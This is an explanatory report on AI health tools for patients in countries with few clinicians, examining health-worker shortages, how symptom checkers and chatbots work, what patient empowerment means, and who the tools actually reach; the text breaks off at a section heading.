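# AI health tools for patients in countries with few clinicians: access, usefulness and trust

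## The health systems, the tools and the argument for them

AI health tools for patients are programs that take a question or a description of symptoms and return health information, a list of possible causes, or advice on where to seek care and how soon. People use them through an app, text messages, WhatsApp or a voice call. Companies, charities and governments have promoted them in low- and middle-income countries (a World Bank grouping by income per person) because many people there live far from any doctor or nurse and a growing number own a phone. Supporters expect the tools to widen access to care and give patients more control over their health. Whether that happens depends on clinics, roads and household money as well as on the software.

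### How few clinicians there are

The most complete recent count comes from the GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators (2026), in *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*. GBD is the Global Burden of Disease Study, a worldwide research programme that estimates illness, death and health resources country by country. The collaborators combined surveys, censuses and government records from 204 countries and territories. For 2023 they estimated these numbers of workers per 10,000 people:

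| Country | Doctors | Nurses | Midwives | Community health workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Niger | 0.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| Malawi | 2.3 | 7.4 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Uganda | 2.6 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Kenya | 3.0 | 20.6 | 0.2 | 18.5 |
| Tanzania | 4.1 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| United Kingdom | 41.4 | 87.7 | 5.8 | 0.1 |

The UK has one doctor for about 240 people, Uganda one for about 3,800 and Chad one for roughly 17,000. The African figures are rough because they come from a statistical model that fills gaps in sparse records. Uganda's estimate of 2.6 doctors per 10,000 people has an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 5.2, but even at the top of that range the UK has eight times as many doctors per head.

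Health workers also tend to cluster in towns, as Our World in Data notes beside its chart of doctors per head, so a rural district will usually have fewer per head than the national average in the table.

Estimates of the total shortage are much less certain than these ratios because they depend on a judgement of how much care is enough. The GBD collaborators estimated the fewest health workers a country can have and still score 80 out of 100 on an index of whether people get effective care. For doctors, the minimum was 23.8 per 10,000 people. Measured against such minimums, the world lacked 34.4 million health workers in 2023, including 23.9 million nurses and midwives. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the shortage of nurses that year at 5.8 million. There are far too few midwives to explain the difference, so it must come mostly from the choice of benchmark.

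### Who gives care instead

In much of Africa, the person who diagnoses a patient is a clinical officer. *Investigating the Potential for Clinical Decision Support in Sub-Saharan Africa With AFYA* (Schmude, Salim and colleagues, 2022) describes the job in Tanzania. Clinical officers train for three years after secondary school, then diagnose and treat common conditions and perform minor surgery. After three years of practice, they can train for two more years to become assistant medical officers, who may perform caesarean sections and remove an appendix. Tanzania has about 52% of the health workers it needs.

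Community health workers rank below clinical officers. They are local people with brief training who give basic care and refer patients to clinics. Some countries rely heavily on them. For every 10,000 people, the Democratic Republic of the Congo has 54 community health workers and fewer than three doctors. Kenya has about six for each doctor. Tanzania has only 3.4 per 10,000 people, about a third as many as its nurses and slightly fewer than its doctors, so a plan that assumes a health worker in every village would fail there.

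For a fever or a cough, the nearest source of help is often a shop that sells medicines, where the person behind the counter may have little or no training. Qualified pharmacists and their assistants number 1.2 per 10,000 people in Uganda and 0.4 in Chad. Many shopkeepers who sell medicines would not appear in those numbers, because a census would list them under retail. Drug sellers matter a good deal for judging AI tools, because a patient without the tool would frequently buy something over the counter and only sometimes see a clinician.

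More clinicians would not fix everything. Schmude and colleagues cite a World Bank report in which half of rural health workers in Tanzania could not diagnose five common conditions. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026).

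### The three delays

Public health researchers have a standard way of describing where patients fail to get timely care. In *Too far to walk*, Thaddeus and Maine (1994) reviewed research on why women die in pregnancy and childbirth, as part of a programme that joined Columbia University with teams in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. They focused on the time between the start of a complication and its outcome, reasoning that prompt and adequate treatment usually saves the woman. They divided that time into three delays: in deciding to seek care, in reaching a facility, and in getting adequate treatment after arrival.

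*Factors associated with maternal mortality in Malawi* turned the model into a checklist. A death was classed as involving a delay in deciding to seek care if, for instance, the woman had no money of her own, her husband was away, or nobody recognised the complication. It involved a delay in reaching care if the journey took more than an hour, and a delay in receiving care if she waited more than 30 minutes between arrival and assessment or treatment, or if there was a shortage of equipment.

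The delays also reinforce one another. In a retrospective on the 1994 article, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health lists distance, cost and quality as influences on all of them. A woman who expects a three-hour walk, a fee she cannot pay and a nurse without drugs may reasonably stay at home even when she knows something is wrong.

Phone software mainly affects the decision to seek care. A woman can learn from it that heavy bleeding after birth is an emergency. It can help a little with the journey by listing the nearest open clinic, but it does almost nothing about drug shortages. Thaddeus and Maine were writing about emergencies in childbirth, where delay is nearly always bad, whereas many people who consult a health app have a cold. The useful advice for them is to rest and save the bus fare, so a good tool has to help people recognize when they don't need a clinic as well as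 when they do.

### The tools and how they work

**Symptom checkers** are the oldest design. They ask set questions, list likely conditions and indicate how urgently to seek care. Ada, from the Berlin company Ada Health, is the best documented in East Africa. Doctors write a medical knowledge base that records which symptoms go with which diseases and how strongly. The company uses it to define a Bayesian network, a statistical model that first estimates each disease's probability from how common it is, then revises the estimate with every answer. The user enters her age and main complaint, then basic facts such as pregnancy, diabetes or smoking. The program picks each next question by how much the answer would help narrow the list. At the end she sees the possible conditions and a recommended next step, such as treating herself at home, visiting a clinic within days or going to hospital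 now.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of feverish children in a Ugandan district have malaria, against 1 in 1,000 in Berlin, and that shivering is three times as common with malaria as with other fevers. In Uganda the odds of malaria start at 30 to 70, and shivering triples them to 90 to 70, a probability of 56%. In Berlin, the same symptom gives a probability of about 0.3%. A program with German starting figures would therefore badly underestimate the chance of malaria in Uganda, however good its doctors were. For its Swahili version, Ada Health (2019) adjusted 160 disease models to conditions in Tanzania and East Africa.

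**Text-message helplines** work on the simplest phones and use AI only to sort messages. A pregnant woman sends a question in her own words. A classifier, a program trained on past messages that people sorted by hand, assigns it a topic and a level of urgency. A routine question about diet gets a reply that clinicians wrote in advance. A message about bleeding or a baby that has stopped moving goes to the top of a queue for a nurse, who answers or phones back. Maternal health services in Kenya and South Africa follow roughly this pattern.

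The main danger is undertriage, in which the system treats a case as less urgent than it is. The operator can reduce it by setting the classifier to flag more messages, but then nurses, who are already in short supply, spend more time reading harmless ones.

The term "chatbot" covers different kinds of tool. Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers (2025), in *Lessons from the Frontier*, review four pilots in Peru, Kenya and Nigeria. The Kenyan bot, Nena, used a decision tree to answer questions about sexual and reproductive health. Software interpreted each question and directed the user to a reply that staff had already written. Such a bot cannot invent facts, but it answers unanticipated questions poorly or not at all.

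The Peruvian bot, Avatr, used a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word and can therefore answer free-form questions. LLMs can give fluent but false answers, and the usual precaution is retrieval-augmented generation. Health staff collect documents they have checked, software searches them for passages relevant to each question, and the model writes its answer from those passages. The Peruvian team set up Avatr to draw only on material that its health workers had curated. Answers can still be wrong if the search returns irrelevant passages or the model misreads what it is given.

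For people who cannot read easily, a developer can add one program that turns a spoken question into text for the LLM and another that reads the answer aloud. Each conversion can introduce errors, and speech recognition tends to be weaker in languages with few recordings to train on. Some chatbots use the whole conversation when they answer, while simpler ones use only the latest message. If a woman tells a simpler chatbot that she is pregnant, and two messages later that she has a headache, it may give her advice about an ordinary headache.

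A symptom checker leads the user through a series of questions. An LLM chatbot lets her type anything, which feels much more natural, but its answer depends heavily on what she thinks to mention unless the developers have designed it to prompt her for details.

**Decision aids for clinicians** reach patients only through the clinician. Agweyu and colleagues studied one called AI Consult in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. As the clinical officer documents a visit in the electronic medical record, an LLM reviews the notes and raises a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful. The officer decides whether to change course. The LLM cost about four US cents per patient. Schmude and colleagues set out to test a different kind of aid, a prototype from Ada, in a hospital in Dar es Salaam. There the clinical officer goes through the symptom questions with the patient on a tablet and gets back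 a list of possible conditions. Decision aids might improve the care patients get once they arrive, which a tool on the patient's phone cannot do.

### The argument in five premises

Makers of these tools tend to go quickly from describing a shortage of clinicians to claiming benefits for patients. When Ada Health launched its Swahili app in 2019, it said it was "unlocking access" to health information and advice for more than 100 million people in East Africa, and that the app aimed to "empower patients to make informed decisions about their own health". Nahya Salim, a paediatrician at Muhimbili University in Dar es Salaam, which helped to adapt the app, argued in the same announcement that training more doctors and health workers would hardly be enough to close the gap. That is hard to dispute. But the app ran only on iOS and Android, and the 100 million figure is the number of people who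 speak Swahili, including those without a device that could run it.

Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues make a better case for the tools by describing what users of the four pilots valued. Nena's users could ask about sex without embarrassment, at any hour, and most trusted the answers. A private conversation with a program that is never impatient is valuable where the alternative is a crowded clinic and a nurse who knows the user's mother. Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues also stress that a chatbot needs the rest of the health system around it.

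To get from "the tool exists" to "the patient is better off", the argument needs five premises:

1. The tool reaches the patient.
2. The advice is right, and she can get it out of the tool.
3. She trusts it to the right degree.
4. She acts on it.
5. The care she then gets is good.

The sections that follow test each premise against the evidence.

Patients need more than a phone to use these tools. Everyone in the Peruvian pilot had a phone and mobile data, but several lacked the skills to use the chatbot. People may also be unaware that the service exists, or share a phone with a husband who reads the messages.

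Even when a model can give the right answer, a patient can come away without it because they left out a symptom or misread the reply. Whether the advice is correct also depends on the model's training data. *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South?* (Hussain, Bresnahan and Zhuang, 2025) reviewed 24 studies and concluded that health applications trained on data from rich countries need recalibrating before they work in poorer ones.

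Trust differs from the argument's other premises because more of it is not always better. Patients ignore good warnings when they trust a tool too little and follow bad reassurances when they trust it too much. The argument requires calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how often the tool is right.

Patients who try to act on a tool's advice again face delays in deciding to seek care and in travelling to it. The Kenyan pilot sent users 1,119 referrals to a local clinic but could not determine whether anyone used one. This gap in the evidence is common because developers can easily count the advice they send but have no simple way to see who turns up at a clinic.

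The premise about good care applies only when the advice is to seek care. A man who correctly learns that his cough will pass has benefited without visiting a clinic. Some people would add that understanding one's own body is a benefit in itself, a view that depends on what "empower" means.

### How the losses multiply

None of the premises sounds demanding on its own. The trouble is that a patient who needs a clinic has to get through the whole chain. Take 1,000 women in a rural district, each with a problem that a clinic could treat. The rates below are invented:

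| Step | Share who get through | Women remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reaches her | 60% | 600 |
| She gets correct advice | 70% | 420 |
| She acts on it | 60% | 252 |
| She gets good care | 70% | 176 |

Every step works for a clear majority, yet only about 176 of the 1,000 women benefit. Trust has no row of its own because it is part of the step of acting on the advice. If a better model always gave correct advice and nothing else changed, 252 women would benefit, a gain of 76. If instead the tool reached everyone and the quality of its advice stayed the same, 294 would.

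The calculation is valid only if each rate describes the women who got through the step before. Researchers usually measure the rates separately, on different groups of people, and multiplying those rates can be badly misleading. The women whom an app reaches probably have more money and live closer to town, so they may also be better able to afford the journey. If the same women tended to get past every obstacle, as many as 600 could benefit. If each obstacle stopped different women, nobody might benefit, because the four losses measured over all 1,000 women would add up to 1,400. Only a study that follows the same people from first message to final outcome can show where in that range a real tool falls.

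The figure of 176 is also too high an estimate of how many women the tool helped, because some of them would have gone to the clinic anyway. If 100 of them would have, the tool helped 76.

In this example, 180 women get wrong advice, which tells them to stay at home. That is slightly more than the number who benefit. If they follow advice at the same 60% rate as everyone else, 108 stay at home, some of whom would otherwise have gone to be seen. If a publicity campaign persuaded every user to follow the tool's advice, the number who end up with good care would rise from 176 to 294, but the number who follow wrong advice would also rise, from 108 to 180.

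## What it means to empower a patient

Researchers don't agree on what it means to empower a patient, which makes Ada Health's promise to "empower patients" harder to check. *Conceptualising patient empowerment* (Bravo, Edwards and colleagues, 2015) found 67 articles that defined the term. The most frequently cited definition appeared in only 11% of them, and 38% cited no published definition. *Patient empowerment* (Varela, Gallamore and colleagues, 2025) describes a later review that counted 39 definitions, used inconsistently.

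The most cited definition comes from Funnell and colleagues' 1991 work on diabetes education. They consider people empowered when they know enough to decide rationally, have the control and resources to carry out the decision, and have enough experience to judge whether it worked. WHO's *Community empowerment* defines empowerment more broadly, as the process of people getting more say in whatever affects how they live.

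A narrower definition is enough for judging a health tool. A tool empowers a patient if it leaves her better able than she would otherwise be to understand her health, make decisions about it and carry them out. *Patient empowerment* (McAllister, Dunn and colleagues, 2012) summarises research in which patients of genetic counselling services described matching benefits. They valued knowing why a condition had happened, having options to choose between, and being able to do something about it. Many valued the service even though their health did not improve, as most genetic conditions have no cure.

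### Access, information, literacy and compliance

Suppose a nurse has prescribed daily tablets to a pregnant woman with high blood pressure. She has access to care if the clinic is open, close enough and affordable. She has information once a text message warns her that untreated high blood pressure can cause fits. *Assessing the predictive power of psychological empowerment and health literacy* defines health literacy as the ability to obtain, process and understand what a person needs to make a health decision. A woman with enough health literacy knows to keep taking the tablets on days when she feels well. Taking them only because the nurse told her to is compliance. To be empowered, she must understand why she needs them, be able to go back and ask for a different drug if this one makes her faint, and be able to get that drug.

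Developers often assume that giving patients information is enough to empower them. *Empowerment through health self-testing apps* (Kapeller and Loosman, 2023) examines apps that let people test themselves for skin cancer, hearing loss or memory problems. The user typically gets a score and a suggestion to see a doctor, but does not learn whether the result could be a false alarm, how serious the disease would be, or whom to ask.

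Researchers also confuse empowerment with compliance. *Mobile Health in Chronic Disease Management and Patient Empowerment* points out that studies of health apps often count patients as empowered when they follow medical advice more closely. A pill count can't distinguish a patient who only obeys from one who has understood the advice and agreed to it. If the advice doesn't suit them, only the patient who understands it is likely to notice. Genetic counselling can succeed both with a patient who chooses a test and with one who refuses it after the same conversation.

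### Confidence without knowledge

Schulz and Nakamoto (2013), in *Health literacy and patient empowerment in health communication*, argued that literacy and empowerment vary separately. They used "empowerment" for a state of mind, which they borrowed from management research. Patients have it to the degree that they find looking after their health meaningful, feel competent at it, feel that the choices are their own and believe that those choices make a difference. None of this requires them to be right. Combining the two scales gives four kinds of patient:

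| | Feels little control | Feels in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows little** | High-needs patient, who cannot choose well and lacks the drive to try | Dangerous self-manager, who makes confident choices that may do harm |
| **Knows a lot** | Needlessly dependent patient, who leaves to clinicians decisions she could make | Effective self-manager, who uses care when it helps |

In *Health Literacy and Patient Empowerment*, Camerini and Schulz (2015) tested the scheme on 273 people with chronic low back pain in Switzerland and northern Italy. Patients took a twelve-question knowledge test and rated how much control they felt. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.09), which supports the claim that knowledge and a sense of control vary separately.

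The 61 confident patients with below-median knowledge reported no more pain, disability or misuse of painkillers than the others. This is weak reassurance for a district with few clinicians, though. Healthcare providers had recruited everyone in the study, so all were already in care, and mistakes with back pain are less dangerous than mistakes with malaria. The median score on the knowledge test was also 63%, so some patients in the low group may have known a fair amount.

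A fluent chatbot could plausibly raise a user's confidence faster than her knowledge. *Patient Behavior and the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2013) warned of "illusory patient empowerment" in its subtitle, years before LLM chatbots existed.

### Three hard cases

An app correctly advises a woman with a fever and a hot, swollen breast to see a clinician within a day. She understands her condition and decides to go, but the visit would cost a week's income, so she stays at home. *The Limits of Empowerment* (Morley and Floridi, 2019) criticises health policy in England for concentrating on whether people can make a reasoned decision, when acting on it depends on income, education and the people around them. By that standard, the app has not empowered this woman, although it has informed her.

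The app would expand what she can actually do if it listed a free clinic, or if the word "urgent" persuaded her brother to lend her the fare. But she could also end up worse off than if she had never asked. Kapeller and Loosman warn that promises of control can lead others to blame users who had no means of acting. A nurse, for example, might later ask her why she ignored the advice.

A man with diarrhoea mixes a rehydration solution because an app recommended it, and he recovers without knowing why it works. His recovery is probably worth more to him than any lesson in physiology, but he got better by following the app's advice rather than by understanding his treatment.

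One decent objection comes from Morley and Floridi, who argue that choosing to be guided can itself be an exercise of autonomy. They quote the Royal College of Surgeons making the same point about patients who prefer to follow a surgeon's recommendation. This applies to the man only if he could have asked for reasons and chose not to. The other objection is that dependable access to good advice adds to what he can do, just as a map helps a traveller get around even if he would be lost without it. It does, but the man has no way of spotting a bad answer, so he is at best a little more empowered, and only until the phone breaks or the service closes.

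After talking to a chatbot, a man with typhoid is sure that he has malaria, so he buys malaria tablets and feels in control. He is empowered, though dangerous, by Schulz and Nakamoto's definition. Funnell's definition would not count him as empowered, because he lacks the knowledge to decide well. The dispute is partly about words, but Ada Health and others promise "informed decisions", so it is fair to hold them to the definition that requires knowledge.

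A well-informed person could also have guessed malaria and been wrong, since it may have been the most likely cause. The difference is that he would have Funnell's third element, the ability to judge whether the decision worked. He would know to get tested if the fever persisted after a few days of treatment.

### A trial of lessons in China

The largest trial relevant to patients' understanding comes from China. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with patients, caregivers and community health workers to build P&P Care, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Older people told the team that they did not know how to start a conversation with a chatbot and worried about giving it the wrong information, so the team made video lessons of 30 seconds or less on how to start and end a consultation, manage its length and steer its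 content.

They analysed results from 2,113 people in 11 provinces, 59% of them rural. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot. Chance decided only whether a participant got the lessons beforehand, so the trial tests the lessons and cannot show whether the chatbot is better than nothing. Li and colleagues explain that an ordinary-care group was impractical, because primary care doctors were scarce and reluctant to let anyone record their work. (A separate Chinese trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, did include patients who had no chatbot.)

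The main outcome was "objective awareness of health needs", which assessors scored by reading the conversations without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Both averages were below 3.5 out of 5, the target the team set when testing prototypes. The lessons raised scores less for rural participants (0.53) than for urban ones (0.73).

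The assessors judged awareness from how the conversation went, which is a weakness because the lessons taught people how to talk to the chatbot. People who had taken the lessons also had longer conversations, about 1,500 words against 1,200, which may have given the assessors more signs of awareness to find. Nobody tested what participants knew a week later. The trial also couldn't show whether they made better decisions, since the team told them not to manage an illness on the chatbot's advice without a clinician.

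Participants also rated their own awareness, and the two groups barely differed, at 3.79 with the lessons and 3.72 without. Both groups rated themselves higher than the assessors did, by an average of 1.37 points without the lessons and 0.83 with them. The gap was smaller with the lessons because the assessors' ratings were higher while self-ratings were about the same. Li and colleagues note that overconfidence may lead people to delay seeking care and that underconfidence may cause needless anxiety.

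The team's blog post about the trial, *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, goes further. It reports that participants, "especially older adults", gained confidence in understanding and managing their own health, and that the lessons turned passive patients into active agents. The team may well have seen this in person, but the trial didn't measure confidence. The lessons had no measured effect on self-rated awareness, the closest outcome. Participants aged 40 and over gained more in judged awareness than younger ones (0.76 points against 0.38), but that is a gain in understanding, not confidence. Self-rated and judged awareness differed so much that more confidence without more understanding would not have been good news.

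### When families decide together

All of this assumes that a patient makes her own decisions, but many households do not work that way. Anand's *Building Agency Among Women Through a Pregnancy Care Chatbot* describes research by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit piloting a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers. Rutuja, a 27-year-old graduate, asked it nothing during a test session and said she would do as her mother told her when caring for the baby after the birth. Sarita, also 27 and pregnant for the third time, asked nothing either, because she felt shy and never asked questions.

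A record of who used the chatbot would not distinguish Rutuja from Sarita. Rutuja had friends to consult and already used ChatGPT to interpret her medical reports, so leaving decisions to her mother looks like a choice. Sarita's silence looks more like a habit others taught her, and Anand writes that women in patriarchal families have limited agency and little encouragement to ask questions. A useful test of empowerment is whether a woman could get an answer, or care, if the rest of her family disagreed with her.

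Family involvement can help or hurt by that test. In Mumbai, where many couples live away from their extended families, ARMMAN's researchers often saw husbands question doctors and encourage their wives to do the same. *Interaction Empowerment in Mobile Health* argues that developers should strengthen communication across the whole network of people around a patient, since individuals benefit from that too. This is surely right in an emergency such as dangerous bleeding, because whoever controls the money needs to know about the danger.

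Empowering the family as a unit is less clearly right for contraception, where a husband who reads the tool's answers may use them to overrule his wife. A household can get better access to care while one member loses her say in it. Anyone who claims that a tool empowers "families" should therefore specify which members gained.

### Sending people to clinics

Many tools end every conversation with an instruction, such as to visit a clinic within two days. Users often need this kind of direction. A woman who is bleeding heavily after birth should not have to work through her options before being told to get care. Morley and Floridi hold that steering people's choices is paternalistic even when done openly, but they accept that it is sometimes justified, for instance to stop someone stepping in front of a train.

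Most users are not in that position. For them, advice to seek care is more empowering if it explains why they should go, which signs would make the visit more urgent, and what they can sensibly do if they can't go. Kapeller and Loosman suggest similar additions, including which professionals work nearby and what the alternatives are if none do. Each addition makes the message longer, and some users won't finish it, so the instruction has to come first.

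Whether a tool empowers patients also depends on who runs it. *Critical AI Health Literacy as Liberation Technology* distinguishes the AI that patients choose for themselves from the AI that health organisations use, typically to standardise work, enforce compliance and control risk. A ministry with overcrowded hospitals and a private clinic that needs customers might configure the same symptom checker to give different advice, and users would have no way of knowing.

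A tool can also shift power between patient and clinician. *More than Decision Support* (2026) reports that users in China, where patients often feel they must defer to doctors, found LLMs a safer place to ask naive questions. One woman told ARMMAN that she would use its chatbot because nobody there would insult her. This is a gain even without a clinic visit, but if she later takes better questions to a clinic, she still needs a nurse who is willing to answer them.

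### What a study would have to measure

Existing questionnaires mostly record feelings. McAllister and colleagues list several, including the Diabetes Empowerment Scale, which measures patients' belief in their own ability, and the Patient Enablement Instrument, which covers aspects of how much control they think they have. The man with typhoid would score well on both. Recent research on AI has the same limitation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered a chatbot to 5,960 US adults and asked them straight after the conversation whether they felt prepared for their appointment and confident about what to ask. Feeling prepared is useful, but it is only part of empowerment.

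A study that could show empowerment would randomly assign some people to a group without the tool, and would question everyone before the study began and again some months later. It would need to record:

- what each person knows about her own condition, in a test that she takes without the tool, including the signs that a treatment is failing;
- how sure she is of her answers, so that researchers can see whether confidence rises with knowledge or ahead of it;
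- what she decided, why, and who else had a say, in an interview away from her family;
- whether she carried the decision out and, if not, whether money, distance, a relative or the clinic stopped her;
- whether she treated herself wrongly or went without care that she needed.

Researchers should measure health separately from empowerment, because the man with diarrhoea got better without becoming much more empowered, and patients in genetic counselling valued the control they gained when no cure existed. They should also count a well-informed refusal of the tool's advice as a success. Few studies do, and a study that measures only whether users followed the advice would count the refusal as a failure.

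## Who the tools reach

A woman may not use an AI health tool because she has no phone, has one that can't run the tool, or has never heard of it. Even if a researcher sets it up for her in a hospital waiting room, she may never send it a message. Large surveys cover phone access fairly well, but evidence on awareness and use comes from a handful of small studies, mostly of pregnant women already attending hospitals.

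### Phones, internet and reading

In low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone and 32% of people use the internet, according to ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies. In high-income countries both figures exceed 90%.

Women are less likely than men to have either. The trade association of mobile operators publishes estimates for adult women in 2025 in GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026), using more than 16,000 interviews in 14 countries and statistical modelling:

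| | Women who own a mobile phone | Women who use mobile internet | How much less likely than men to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and middle-income countries | 84% | 65% | 12% |
| South Asia | 76% | 51% | 25% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 72% | 35% | 26% |

The phone figures are higher than ITU's because GSMA counts only adults and includes middle-income countries such as Kenya and Nigeria. In sub-Saharan Africa, twice as many women own a phone as use mobile internet, so a service that runs on ordinary text messages could reach up to twice as many of them as a chatbot on WhatsApp. The share of women there who use mobile internet rose from 23% in 2017 to 35% in 2025, but the population grew so fast that the number who don't use it also rose, from 211 million to 226 million.

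Internet use is lower still in rural areas. ITU's *Wide Internet use gap between rural and urban areas persists* (2023) put it at 57% in African towns, 23% in the African countryside, and 17% among rural people in low-income countries. These rates have probably risen since. The gap between women and men tends to be two to three times wider in rural areas than in towns, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). So a poor woman living far from any doctor, the patient whom supporters of these tools have in mind, is among the people least likely to be online.

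Poor signal explains little of why so few Africans use mobile internet on their own device. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* reports that mobile broadband covers 92% of Africans, but only 28% use it this way. The price of a phone explains much more. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that only 24% of Africa's population owned a smartphone in 2024, compared with 56% worldwide. GSMA (2026) estimates that a basic internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 76% of a month's income at the end of 2025.

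Phones have become more expensive since then because AI data centres need the same memory chips, and some of the people the chatbots are meant for can no longer afford one. GSMA reports that the price of memory more than doubled in the six months to early 2026, then rose another 80–90% in a single quarter.

People in low- and middle-income countries say the main things keeping them offline are handset prices and a lack of reading and digital skills. Text messages solve the price problem, but a woman who can't read needs someone to read them to her, so they are no longer private.

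### Phone owners who don't use the tools

Most pregnant women surveyed at one Nigerian hospital owned a smartphone, but few had asked an AI tool a health question. For *Awareness, Use, and Perceived Accuracy of Generative AI Tools among Antenatal Patients*, Obiajunwa, Firimotobou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 249 women in English or Igbo at the Federal Medical Centre in Umuahia. Of these, 175 (70.3%) owned a smartphone, 80 (32.1%) had heard of ChatGPT or a similar tool, and 25 (10.0%) had ever asked one a health question. At least 150 smartphone owners had therefore never done so.

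Lack of awareness was the main barrier to use, as 169 women didn't know the tools existed. Many women also said they doubted the tools' accuracy, which is a matter of trust rather than reach.

The team ran short of time and recruited fewer than the 394 women it had aimed for, which leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points. A bigger limitation is that these women were attending a referral hospital and nearly a quarter had tertiary education, so awareness is probably lower in villages. Some women may also have used AI without knowing it by that name, since Obiajunwa and colleagues cite national surveys in which about 70% of Nigerian internet users had interacted with AI tools.

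The earlier example assumed that the tool reached 60% of 1,000 women, and 176 benefited. If it reached 10% and the other rates stayed the same, about 29 would benefit. Nobody had offered the women in Umuahia a chatbot, though, so the 10% figure describes reach when a tool is available but not offered to patients.

In *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* (Urdu for "there is no question"), Hameed, Umar and colleagues (2026) introduced a maternal health chatbot to 48 pregnant women in Lahore during antenatal visits in July and August 2025. Most of the women were attending a non-profit teaching hospital that serves low- and middle-income families. The chatbot ran on WhatsApp, accepted typed or spoken questions, and replied in both text and speech. By September, nine women had used it, five of them more than once.

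In the group, 71% (about 34 people) had their own smartphone, 21% shared one and 8% had none. At least 25 of the owners never used the chatbot, so lack of phones can't account for the low use.

The women often didn't have access to a phone even when there was one in the household. Three-quarters lived with their extended families. Husbands took the phones when they went out, in-laws monitored their use, and children interrupted chats. One woman agreed to an interview only after informing her husband. Another, aged 20, liked the chatbot but wanted to know whether "whatever it says will have any effect on my household". None of the women expecting a first child used the chatbot independently. Shared phones are common well beyond Lahore. About 710 million people worldwide went online on a shared phone in 2024, according to *Billions still offline despite mobile internet surge*.

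Many of the women also had nothing they would call a question, and some said so before describing dizziness, anaemia or persistent pain. A teacher who was nine months pregnant, in hospital with gestational diabetes and short of breath, hadn't sought help because she believed this was "just what a mother has to endure". Like Sarita in ARMMAN's test session, these women would appear in a usage log as people who didn't need the service. Hameed and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should turn a remark such as "I feel dizzy" into a question, check in from time to time, and give relatives a role without taking control away from the woman.

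Nine users out of 48 is a small count, from a few weeks in one city. Several women thought of the chatbot as something to consult when they needed it, like a doctor's phone number, so some may have used it later. The women were also attending hospital and had a doctor to ask. Women without a doctor might use a chatbot more, or even less if the relatives who keep them from the clinic also control the phone.

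### Signing up and staying

Enrolment figures can be misleading for a service that works only with repeated use. In *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, Klapow, Zinser and colleagues (2026) followed 1,293 parents and other caregivers in Jamaica, Malaysia and the Philippines who had enrolled in ParentText, a five-week parenting programme on WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. The median participant used it for two days and completed one module, and 93.8% completed less than a quarter of the content. In two of the three countries, fewer than one in five were still active on the seventh day.

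Part of the problem was that the platforms' rules limit follow-up messages when people have stopped replying. The programme also sent too many messages, and its sign-up process put people off. Klapow and colleagues propose judging such programmes by "effective access" as well as enrolment. A panel drew up 29 changes, which the team is now testing in another trial.

How far the result applies to other tools depends on whether they need continued use. Someone who gets a good answer about a rash from a symptom checker has what she needed, even if she never opens it again. A pregnancy service is closer to ParentText, because a woman who stops reading in the third month will miss advice about bleeding in the eighth.

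Content can affect whether people return. Nena, the Kenyan chatbot on sexual and reproductive health, had 2,421 users when it offered only health information, and 644 of them (27%) came back. After its developers added material on sexual pleasure, 1,204 of its 2,445 users (49%) came back. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed too. Still, young Kenyans had told the developers that they wanted to read about sexual pleasure and could not find a credible source on it.

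### Language, voice and basic phones

The other pilots that Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues review ran into language problems. In June 2024, the charity HelpMum and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural research, tested a chatbot with about 25 users in Lagos, Nigeria. The chatbot encouraged parents to vaccinate their children. English is an official language in Nigeria, but not everyone in the target group read it well enough to use the chatbot. A similar South African study enrolled only people who could take part in English, which excluded others from the evidence as well as the service.

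In Peru, the developers of Avatr wanted it to work in Quechua and Aymara, which people speak mainly in rural areas. They found no LLM that could converse well in either language, because the available models had been trained on too little text in them. They kept to Spanish rather than risk inaccurate or even abusive replies. Newer models may do better, but the scarcity of text in these languages remains a problem for any developer.

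The Peruvian team most wanted to help the country's most vulnerable patients, but it also failed to secure a partnership with the public institutions that usually treat them. It instead tested Avatr with breast cancer patients recovering from surgery at a clinic in Lima, though some of them lived outside the city. Two patients needed a carer's help to use it.

The company mDoc changed Kem, its Nigerian wellbeing coach, to reach more people. Early users struggled with long answers and medical terms, so mDoc made the replies shorter and plainer. It began testing spoken questions after finding that some people who struggled to type already used voice input in other apps. For people with basic phones, it added a menu service that runs over the phone network and needs no internet.

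A menu on a basic phone can reach people who have no smartphone, but it is a less capable tool. Kem's users found that fixed replies limited the conversation, and they thought the more complex AI was easier to use and more appealing. The four pilots show who could use a health chatbot, but not who could get a diagnosis from one, because none of them diagnosed anyone or gave advice specific to a patient.

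### How PROMPTS grew

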